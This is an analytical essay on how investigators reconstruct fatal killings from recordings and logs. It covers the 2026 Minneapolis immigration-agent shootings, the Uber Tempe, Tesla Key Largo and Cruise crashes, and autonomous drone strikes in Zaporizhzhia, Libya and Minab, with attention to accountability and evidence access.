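An agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in her car on 7 January. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that she had "weaponized her vehicle" and tried to kill officers, and President Trump said that she had run over Ross. Hickman, Hesson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence contradicts Trump immigration officials' accounts of violent encounters*, describe videos from several positions in which the car moves forward with its wheels turned away from Ross, who fires three times as it passes.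 Ross and the car appeared to touch, but the reporters could not tell whether the car had struck him or he had touched it.

Ross was also filming on his own phone when he fired. Devine, Bordeaux and colleagues report in *Cell phone footage raises new questions about ICE agent's tactics* that officials welcomed this footage as proof that he had acted in self-defence, while a former senior official thought that an agent who uses one hand to hold a phone cannot feel very threatened. The phone was not pointing at Good when Ross fired, and it did not capture any contact with the car. The agents were not wearing body cameras. Ross's recording therefore leaves out the point in dispute, and people who watched the rest of it came to opposite conclusions, as Kahan's viewers did with the Georgia car chase.

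Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, died on 24 January. About two and a half hours later, DHS announced that he had approached officers with a handgun and violently resisted when they tried to disarm him, and that he seemed to want to "massacre law enforcement". Its head, Kristi Noem, said he had been brandishing the weapon. *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026), by the website FactCheck.org, compares those statements with several news organisations' analyses of bystanders' videos. In the videos, Pretti holds a phone. Several agents force him to the ground, one takes a gun from his waistband, and the first of about ten shots follows less than a second later. He had a permit for the gun.

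Customs and Border Protection, whose officers fired at Pretti, had evidence against the official account within days. Bustillo (2026), in *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death*, describes a preliminary assessment by the agency's oversight office, which drew on footage from the officers' body cameras. According to the assessment, Pretti resisted arrest, an agent shouted several times that he had a gun, and two officers fired about five seconds later. The assessment does not mention any attack or threat by Pretti.

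The assessment and the videos leave the hardest question open, which is whether the two who fired knew that a colleague already had the gun. Five seconds after hearing that shout, they may have thought that Pretti could still reach it. In one video an officer searching Pretti's clothes asks where the gun is, and another replies that he has it, which suggests that not every officer knew. Under American law, the main question is what a reasonable officer in their position would have believed, so their sincerity matters less than it would at the European Court of Human Rights. But investigators still have to work out what each of them could see and hear, and the body cameras should be much more useful for that than a phone across the street.

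These official statements were press releases and remarks by politicians. The public has not seen most of what the agents told investigators. The assessment does not indicate that either officer ever claimed Pretti had brandished a gun. The cases are strong evidence that a government can give a false account of a shooting, and weaker evidence that shooters do the same. A decision log would not prevent false government accounts, because a ministry can issue a press release about what its drone detected before anyone outside has read the log.

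The third shooting led to a direct test of an officer's own account. On 14 January an immigration officer, Christian Castro, shot Julio Sosa-Celis in the leg. DHS first said that three men had attacked Castro with a snow shovel and a broom handle and that he fired to save his life. An FBI affidavit, which Hickman and colleagues summarise, still said that men had hit him, but that they had dropped the broom and shovel and were running away when he fired. *ICE officer pleads not guilty to lying about shooting* (Gonzalez and Richer, 2026) describes the later federal indictment, which alleges that nobody hit him with either object and that he shot through the front door of a house as the men were closing it.

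According to Sahan Journal (2026), a city traffic camera exposed the alleged lies. Federal prosecutors had charged Sosa-Celis and another man with assault, but dropped the charges after seeing video evidence. They have since charged Castro with six counts of making false statements, one for each alleged lie, including the claims that the fight lasted about three minutes and that he fired while lying on his back. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer has asked the public to wait for the facts. The Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026), the local prosecutor, has separately charged him with four counts of assault and one of falsely reporting a crime.

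The traffic camera belonged to the city, so the officer's agency could not keep its pictures from investigators. The same was true of the footage in an earlier case near Chicago. After an immigration agent killed Silverio Villegas González in September 2025, DHS said the agent was in hospital with serious injuries. WGBH (2026) reports that local police officers' body cameras showed the agent walking around afterwards.

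### Who had the evidence in Minneapolis

Federal agencies held much of the evidence about the deaths of Good and Pretti and refused to share it. Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension normally investigates shootings by law enforcement officers, but federal authorities kept it out of all three cases. KAXE (2026) reports that the state did not officially have the names of the officers who killed Good and Pretti, and that journalists revealed them. State and county officials sued in January to stop federal agencies from destroying or altering the evidence about Pretti, and sued again in March to obtain evidence in the three shootings. They also appealed to the public and received more than 1,000 submissions.

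On 13 July the county prosecutor, Mary Moriarty, announced that the state had received hard drives of withheld material, including body-camera footage and the officers' statements. The state now also had the car in which Good died. It is unclear why the federal government changed its mind. The state handed over its own files in exchange, and KAXE suggests these may have been valuable enough to bring about the deal. If so, the public's videos helped the state obtain the withheld material.

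Over six months, witnesses forget, and officers have time to see the published videos before anyone independent questions them. The state also received the footage from the agencies whose officers it was investigating, so it needed a way to check that nothing was missing. Digital fingerprints stored with an outside body would have allowed that check, but they would not have made the federal government hand over the files sooner.

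By early December 2026, no criminal charges over either death had become public. YAC News' *Renee Good's family sues ICE agent Jonathan Ross* (2026) reported in early October that Ross remained uncharged, and the county prosecutor had announced no decision on either case by mid-November. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said there would be no federal civil rights investigation into Good's killing, but the Justice Department did open one into Pretti's. ProPublica reported that a department spokesperson would not say whether DHS had shared its body-camera footage with the investigators.

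Pretti's parents told reporters in late October that the federal government had given them no information. The Justice Department replied that it does not usually talk to relatives during an investigation, according to ABC News' *Alex Pretti's parents seek answers from federal government* (2026). That reply falls short of the Minnesota Protocol's standards.

Good's brother and her partner sued Ross and six current or former officials in civil court on 1 October, claiming violations of constitutional rights and a conspiracy to interfere with civil rights. According to Newsweek's *Race against clock to serve ice agent in Renée good killing* (2026), the family has until 30 December to serve the defendants, and by late November the court file showed that three of the seven had been served. Ross was not among them, although proof of service can be filed after the papers are delivered.

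Of the officers in the three shootings, only the one whose target survived faces charges, and the federal charges are about what he said afterwards. Gonzalez and Richer report that a federal prosecutor on the case objected to limiting the charges in this way and has since lost his job. An unnamed source told them that the civil rights inquiry into the shooting continues. Video can much more easily prove that a man was standing when he claims to have been lying down than prove what he feared. If prosecutors generally bring the charges that are easier to prove, recordings may help them punish lying about shootings more than unlawful shootings.

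### How often the account is false

In most of these cases a recording contradicted what officials or shooters had said. The cases became well known because of these contradictions, so they cannot show that people who kill for the state usually give false accounts.

Suppose officers shoot 100 people in a year, cameras record 30 of the shootings, and six of the recordings show that the officer's account was false. Newspapers will report those six and may say little about the other 24. A reader would see six recordings and six false accounts, although the recordings showed a false account in one in five cases. The reader would know nothing about the 70 unrecorded shootings.

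The published collections are selective. Hickman and colleagues examined six encounters with immigration agents, and FOX 9, a Minneapolis television station, reviewed more than two dozen, but both chose encounters in which video or other evidence contradicted or complicated the official version. Another Reuters count, summarized in Ground News' *Trump aides declared 16 DHS shootings since July justified before probes completed*, covers 16 shootings that officials defended before investigators had finished. Evidence later contradicted some of the officials' accounts. This group is less selective because it begins with the official claims, but the summary doesn't say how many were contradicted, so it can't provide a rate. The claims also came from politicians and press officers.

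These cases could overstate or understate how often accounts are false. Charles Ramsey, a former head of the Philadelphia police, told Devine and colleagues that body-camera video mostly shows that officers were justified. He gave no figures, but he had run a large force, and a recording that confirms a report seldom makes the news. But a false account is most likely to go undetected when there is no recording. The public did not know for months that a federal immigration agent had killed Ruben Ray Martinez, a 23-year-old American, in Texas in March 2025. No video had brought the killing to light, and Newsweek's reporters eventually uncovered the agent's role. An officer who knows that cameras are running also has more reason to tell the truth, so false accounts may be less common in recorded shootings than in unrecorded ones.

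Chicago's complaint figures come closest to a proper count of false accounts, because they start from every complaint filed, whether or not a video existed. But they don't show how many accounts were false. A sustained complaint means that the officer did something wrong, which the officer may have admitted, and a complaint may fail because the officer lied successfully. The staged hostage scene gave a rate of false accounts, but only for officers who had little reason to lie.

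A count of how often officers' statements about shootings are wrong on a point that matters to whether the shooting was lawful would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published one. It would require the footage of every shooting by one police force over several years, and each officer's statement from before the officer saw the footage. Statements about what the officer believed would have to be left out, because footage cannot check them. American police forces that make officers write their reports before watching the video already have both the statements and the recordings. Armies mostly do not, and most of the argument about autonomous weapons is about war.

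## Fatal crashes of self-driving cars investigated from their logs

Police forces and armies have shown outsiders very few decision logs, but investigators have read the logs of cars driven by software. Such a car detects people with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), labels them, predicts where they will go, and steers or brakes in response. When it kills someone, its logs can provide the kind of evidence that people hope to get from autonomous weapons. These deaths are the best documented of any caused by machines acting on their own perception.

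However, these cars were not meant to kill anyone, so after a crash everyone agrees that something went wrong. A weapon that kills a person has done what its makers built it to do, and its log may contain nothing to suggest that it killed the wrong person. Crashes therefore test how well investigators can explain a machine's error once they know about it, which is easier than discovering the error.

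### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she had been looking down.

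Uber gave the data from the whole trip to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline built from that data, shortened here.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
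|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two paths above | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
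| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so although she was walking steadily across the road, it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

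By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than Uber's limits allowed. In such emergencies, Uber's software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

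A rough check using the logged speeds suggests that removing the braking delay alone would have achieved little. If the car had instantly applied the software's maximum braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, not much slower than it did. The first few seconds after detection mattered more, because moderate braking then would have stopped the car in time.

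### What the log could answer

From the log, investigators could establish what happened, the first of their four questions, more precisely than from any witness. They could also check it against Volvo's own recorders, which were still running in the car and matched Uber's data on speed and movement. But the recorders held only 8 to 15 seconds of data and none of the software's labels. Investigators depended on Uber for those, though the labels reflected badly on Uber's software, which is a reason to believe them.

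For a crash, the second question becomes why the car hit this person. The log recorded the sequence of labels, but investigators also needed to know how and why Uber had designed the software as it did, including how it treated earlier positions and why Uber had built in the delay. Investigators had to get much of that from Uber's engineers.

Uber and Volvo each simulated the crash to see what might have saved Herzberg. Uber ran a newer version of its software and reported that it would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, on 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Each company tested its own product and stood to gain from a good result, and Volvo assumed that its sensors would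 work perfectly.

The log helped much less with the last two questions, whether anyone had broken the law and who was responsible. The NTSB does not assign fault, but it found evidence relevant to fault, mostly in company records and interviews. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no safety division. Managers rarely looked at the driver-facing video, although between April 2017 and February 2018 they had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. They fired nine and retrained the rest.

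### The safety driver's account

Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat. She said that moments before the crash she had been using the tablet on the dashboard, which showed the car's route and let her flag unusual events for Uber.

The records contradicted much of this. The tablet had logged no touches for the previous 19 minutes. The camera facing Vasquez showed her taking a phone from a backpack before the trip and putting it at the bottom of the centre console. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards that spot. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and was looking there for five of the last six seconds. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

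Her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a phone on her right knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. The evidence for that is strong, but it consists of the direction of her gaze and her account's streaming records. The camera could not see the bottom of the console, and no recording shows which screen she was looking at.

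The car's video made the road look much darker than it was. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which seems to support Vasquez's statement to police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". An investigator with only the video might have concluded that no driver could have reacted in time. But when police returned at the same time of night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so the test overstates what a driver at 44 mph would notice. Even so, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her less hard.

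### Who faced charges

The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. Sheila Polk (2019), the prosecutor there, wrote in a one-page letter that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no reasons in the letter, but she warned that the video probably did not show accurately what had happened and recommended that an expert analyse what a driver would have seen.

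The local office then took back the case against Vasquez and charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled quickly with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. A civil trial might have brought more of the company's internal documents into open court.

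Vasquez may well have been the person most clearly at fault, and the NTSB called her failure to watch the road the probable cause. But investigators also had the most evidence about her, because a camera had filmed her face for the whole trip. They had no such footage of the managers who decided that one person per car was enough. A soldier supervising an autonomous weapon could be in the same position. If the weapon's control station records every glance and keystroke, investigators will know much more about the soldier than about the people who set the weapon's thresholds.

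### The crash data that Tesla had all along

Uber handed over its data in the Tempe case, but in a Florida case the victims' lawyers spent well over a year trying to get the data from the crash.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay alert, so the car was not fully driving itself. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

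Tesla's cars compile a "snapshot" of a crash, which includes what the cameras detected, and send it to the company. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the snapshot was recovered in a lawsuit against Tesla by Angulo and Benavides Leon's family. The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using the identity numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, found no snapshot, and said the car had never sent one. In late summer 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. That autumn their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with proof that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

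The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy the snapshot. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the judge did not find enough evidence of intent but ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data. A Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably deleted its central copy. According to a summary by Singleton Schreiber, the law firm of the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, he said this was probably an accident but did not know how it had happened.

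Police had an earlier chance to get the data. About two months after the crash, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, an officer took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied what he could and told the officer that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted his memory. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that switching the computer on can start automatic software updates, which put the stored evidence at risk. An army that switches on a weapon's computer to test it before investigators have copied the data could lose evidence in the same way.

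The recovered data was clear, but the two sides disagreed about what it proved. A video the plaintiffs' expert made from it shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the spot where the couple stood. Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds, but a driver who was watching could have seen the end of the road before the software registered the vehicle. The distances therefore do not establish which lawyer was right.

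In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that evidence about its handling of the data had inflamed the jury. The judge refused in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) announced a brief supporting the company, and no ruling appears to have followed.

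If Tesla is right that the missing data swayed the jury, losing a record can cost a company a great deal of money. But this happened only because the police had kept a box of electronics for five years and the plaintiffs had found a hacker who could read it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. The family also refused what they called "a lot of money" to settle before the trial. Had they accepted, the public might have learned little about the dispute over the data.

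### What Cruise left out

The third case was not fatal, but it shows how a company can mislead an investigator without losing or deleting any records. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Local News Matters (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect her underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. She was critically injured.

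Cruise reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, as it was required to. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* explains that the report left out the taxi's second movement and the dragging. Regulators reading it would have correctly learned that a human driver had knocked a woman in front of the taxi, but not that the taxi had then dragged her, which no attentive driver would do.

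California withdrew Cruise's permit, and NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false report to influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay another $500,000 under a deal that lets it avoid prosecution if it keeps to the terms. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* notes that officials gave Cruise credit for its internal investigation and later cooperation.

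A company reports on its own car's crash, and the people who write the report have as much reason to leave things out as a police officer who has shot someone. An army summarizing its own drone's log would have the same reason.

### Why the Tempe inquiry worked

The Tempe inquiry went best of the three, and the quality of the log was only one reason. The NTSB is independent of the companies it investigates and can legally compel them to produce evidence. Uber's engineers were available to explain the design, and Uber, Volvo and the Arizona transport department were all formal parties to the investigation. Uber also had good reason to help, because Arizona's governor had suspended its testing there eight days after the crash and the company wanted to return to the road, which it did in Pittsburgh nine months later.

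American law also bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, and the agency does not decide who is to blame, so a company risks less by being frank with it than with a court. This arrangement probably produces better explanations of accidents, and it might persuade an army to explain its software too. But it cannot satisfy human rights law by itself, because an effective investigation of a killing by the state must be able to identify those responsible. That would require a second inquiry, in which the army would have the same reasons to withhold information that Tesla had.

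Even the NTSB relied on Uber to supply the data and play it back. Fortune (2018) reported that the agency depended on Tesla in a similar way after a fatal crash in California. During that investigation, Tesla stated publicly that the driver, who had died and could not dispute the claim, had not had his hands on the wheel.

Armies would have fewer reasons than Uber to cooperate with investigators. They do not need a state governor's permission to keep using a weapon, and a foreign victim's family will rarely bring them before a jury. An army might still cooperate to keep an ally's support or, if the fault could also kill its own soldiers, to protect them.

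### Recorder rules for cars

At the time of the Tempe crash, NHTSA had only voluntary guidance on what automated cars should record, although the NTSB had asked for a standard. Some binding rules now exist. UN Regulation No. 157 took effect in 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Countries that apply the regulation can refuse to approve a car without one.

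A car's recorder mainly shows whether the person or the car was driving, which can settle a case. The NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If a gun can fire either by itself or at a soldier's command, investigators would first need to know which had happened.

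But in Tempe nobody disputed that the software was driving. A recorder that met only the UN rule would not have stored the labels the software gave Elaine Herzberg. Those came from a much fuller log that Uber kept for its own engineering. No international rule requires weapons to carry even the simpler recorder, though some lawyers and campaigners want such a rule.

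## What investigators could learn after strikes by autonomous and AI-assisted weapons

Uber gave investigators its log after the Tempe crash, but after strikes by autonomous and AI-assisted weapons, the side that fired has not given investigators similar help. In Ukraine, investigators recovered a Russian drone's computer from the wreckage. The United States military has not shared its records of the deadliest of these strikes, on a school in Iran.

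### The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

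Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team concluded that the drone's crew had programmed it to fly to that petrol station, and that once it got close, software on board chose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

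The gun on the mast had to pick out intruders among everyone who came near the fence. This drone had a much narrower task, because people had already chosen the place. If the Ukrainian account is right, it still counts as an autonomous weapon, since nobody approved the final choice of target.

### How investigators inferred that nobody was flying it

A pilot can steer a drone by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. A crew can also load coordinates and let the drone fly there alone. Commonly, a pilot picks the target on a screen and software tracks it for the last stretch of the flight. Investigators had to rule out all of these methods before they could conclude that the software had chosen the target.

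Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists the evidence that the drone was autonomous. Drones of this type that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. An explosion could tear an antenna off, but some of the drones had failed to explode and were largely intact. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. A drone piloted by radio has to send video back so that the pilot can see where it is going. The lack of radio signals is better evidence than the missing antennas because it concerns the fatal flight itself.

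The video could instead have travelled through a cable, but the published accounts don't mention the spool that a cable-guided drone carries or the long trail of glass fibre it leaves behind.

The remaining possibility is that the drone simply flew to coordinates. The wreckage contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars, mainly for robots and machine vision. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. The drone may have needed the computer only for this, since a drone that cannot rely on satellite navigation needs a camera and some computing power to find its way. Code on the computer was stronger evidence of target selection. Ukrainian officials said it showed what kinds of object the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack. These included propane tanks, which a drone would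 not need to recognise just to navigate.

Even the code shows only what the drone was able to do. Its crew might have switched the recognition software off, or the drone might never have found a tank before it crashed. If it had hit a tank, that would have given the officials' account some support. But it hit a wall first, and the scene could have looked much the same whether the drone was homing in on a tank or descending towards fixed coordinates.

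Other attacks could help to fill this gap. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and local air defence officials say the targets have included pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. If one of the drones had hit a tanker lorry that parked at a station ten minutes earlier, that would be strong evidence that the software chose the target, because no crew could have loaded the lorry's position before take-off.

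Ukrainian analysts used behaviour in this way for an earlier Russian drone, the V2U. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, they found no parts for operator control and enough computing power to run recognition software. They had also seen the drones select targets independently and use visual markings to fly as a group.

There is some doubt about which drone the computer came from. Kramer writes that the chip in the July attack was not encrypted, and Tom's Hardware mentions modules from that attack and from intact test drones. But Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from those photographs that they were Jetson Orins. That confirmation is the only evidence from outside Ukraine,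 and it does not cover the fatal drone or the code.

### What the drone's computer could answer

The damaged wall, the fragments and the victims' injuries show where the drone exploded and how the three people died, so investigators hardly needed the computer to establish what happened.

It is much harder to say why these three people died. Nothing suggests that the software chose them. The drone failed to clear a building, perhaps because its terrain images were out of date, because the software turned towards a tank without allowing for the building's height, or because gunfire had damaged the drone. Whoever prepared the mission would be at fault for old images, and the people who designed and tested the software would be at fault if it ignored buildings. A decision log with the drone's height, detections and steering commands over the last ten seconds would probably show which explanation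 is right, but nobody has reported finding one. Investigators describe maps and code that people loaded before take-off, but nothing that the drone recorded in flight.

This material is more useful for judging whether the attack was lawful. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, though it can become a military target if it supplies an army. If a pilot had flown the drone into the station, Russia could say the pilot had aimed at a military truck and missed. That excuse is less plausible if the drone carried software trained to look for propane tanks. The list of target categories could also reveal a missing precaution. If it had no category for people, someone launched a drone into a city with no obvious way for it to detect civilians sheltering nearby.

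There is little evidence of who was responsible. Nobody appears to have publicly identified the unit that launched the drone, the officer who chose the station or the engineers who trained the software. The hardware gives some evidence about the supply chain. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes another Jetson Orin that Ukrainian military intelligence found in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings date its manufacture to March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions. But Nvidia told the New York Times that resellers offer the module widely and that it cannot track each device, so investigators may be unable to identify even the purchaser.

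Investigators could learn more by running the software. The intact drones should contain working copies. Investigators could film the approach to the petrol station from the air, once with the tanks visible and once with them covered, and run the software on the footage to see whether it steered towards the tanks. Russia had been testing for about two months by 6 July, so those copies might not match the version that flew that day. No published account mentions anyone running the software in this way.

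### Evidence in the hands of the side that was attacked

Ukraine has the wreckage. Its officials want to show that Russia is trying out new weapons on civilians, and they need foreign help with air defence. These motives are no reason to think that they invented the code, but outsiders have had to trust their description of it. Ukraine could fix this by giving an outside body, such as the International Criminal Court, a complete copy of the computer's memory and a digital fingerprint made when investigators first opened the drone.

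The crew who launched the drone are on the Russian side, where Ukrainian investigators cannot question them, and the same would be true if a pilot had flown it. In a war between states, investigators often get no account from the people responsible, so they can learn more from a machine's remains. But Ukrainians can sometimes intercept the video that a piloted drone sends back to its crew, which may show what the pilot saw and steered towards. A drone that transmits nothing leaves them no such recording.

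The roles could be reversed. Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, and that no deaths from the tests have been reported. If one of those drones killed a family there, Russia would hold the wreckage, while Ukraine would hold the launch orders, the test results and any data the drone had transmitted. An investigator would need material from both governments, and neither would have much reason to hand it over.

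### Two earlier cases with thinner records

Autonomous drones had probably killed people before the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Ukrainian test about two years earlier, when ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers. The public knows about the test mainly from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area.

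A manufacturer has good reason to describe a drone as autonomous and deadly, because those qualities help sell it. His statement does run against his side's interest in one respect, since it gives critics an alarming description of the weapon. But no outsider has published the drones' software, their recordings or an examination of the field.

The dead were enemy soldiers in battle, so few people have pressed for an inquiry. But the law of war protects medics, and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If everything in the area dies, an investigator would want to know whether the software could recognise raised hands and whether anyone had raised them. Only the drones' cameras are likely to have been close enough to see. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when jamming cuts drones off from their operators, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards.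 That is probably true of ten drones that all blew up in a field, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a drone can store its pictures and may fail to explode.

The other case is from Libya. In a 2021 report, the UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on the country said that drones had hunted down troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli in 2020. One of the drones it named was the Kargu-2, a small exploding drone made by the Turkish company STM. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. Many news outlets then reported that a drone had autonomously killed someone for the first time, although the panel had not clearly said that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody.

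STM's chief executive replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The panel had wreckage showing that the drones had reached Libya, which mattered for the embargo. But a Kargu-2 looks the same after an attack whether a person or its software picked the target. The panel did not explain how it knew which had done so, and nobody has since established the answer.

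The Zaporizhzhia investigators had an easier task because the drone they examined apparently had no means of receiving a pilot's instructions. People have argued since 2021 about whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. Even a recorder as simple as the one UN rules require in some cars would have answered that question, if the drone's owner had handed over the data.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. People planned and approved the strike, so investigators could question them, and the investigating military owned the targeting system, the satellite images and the intelligence files. In principle, this kind of attack should be the easiest to explain.

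Nine months later, even the number of dead is uncertain. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, says a Bloomberg investigation in September counted at least 123 children. Erfan's newsletter article, which is hostile to the Trump administration, puts the total at more than 150. Some of these figures are minimums, so they may not conflict, but an inquiry that followed the Minnesota Protocol would aim to identify each of the dead.

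The military had listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and it had once been part of their compound. By early 2016 it had a separate entrance, and from 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the military's systems did not exchange data and that the people choosing targets never saw the analyst's note.

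Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them to work faster, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

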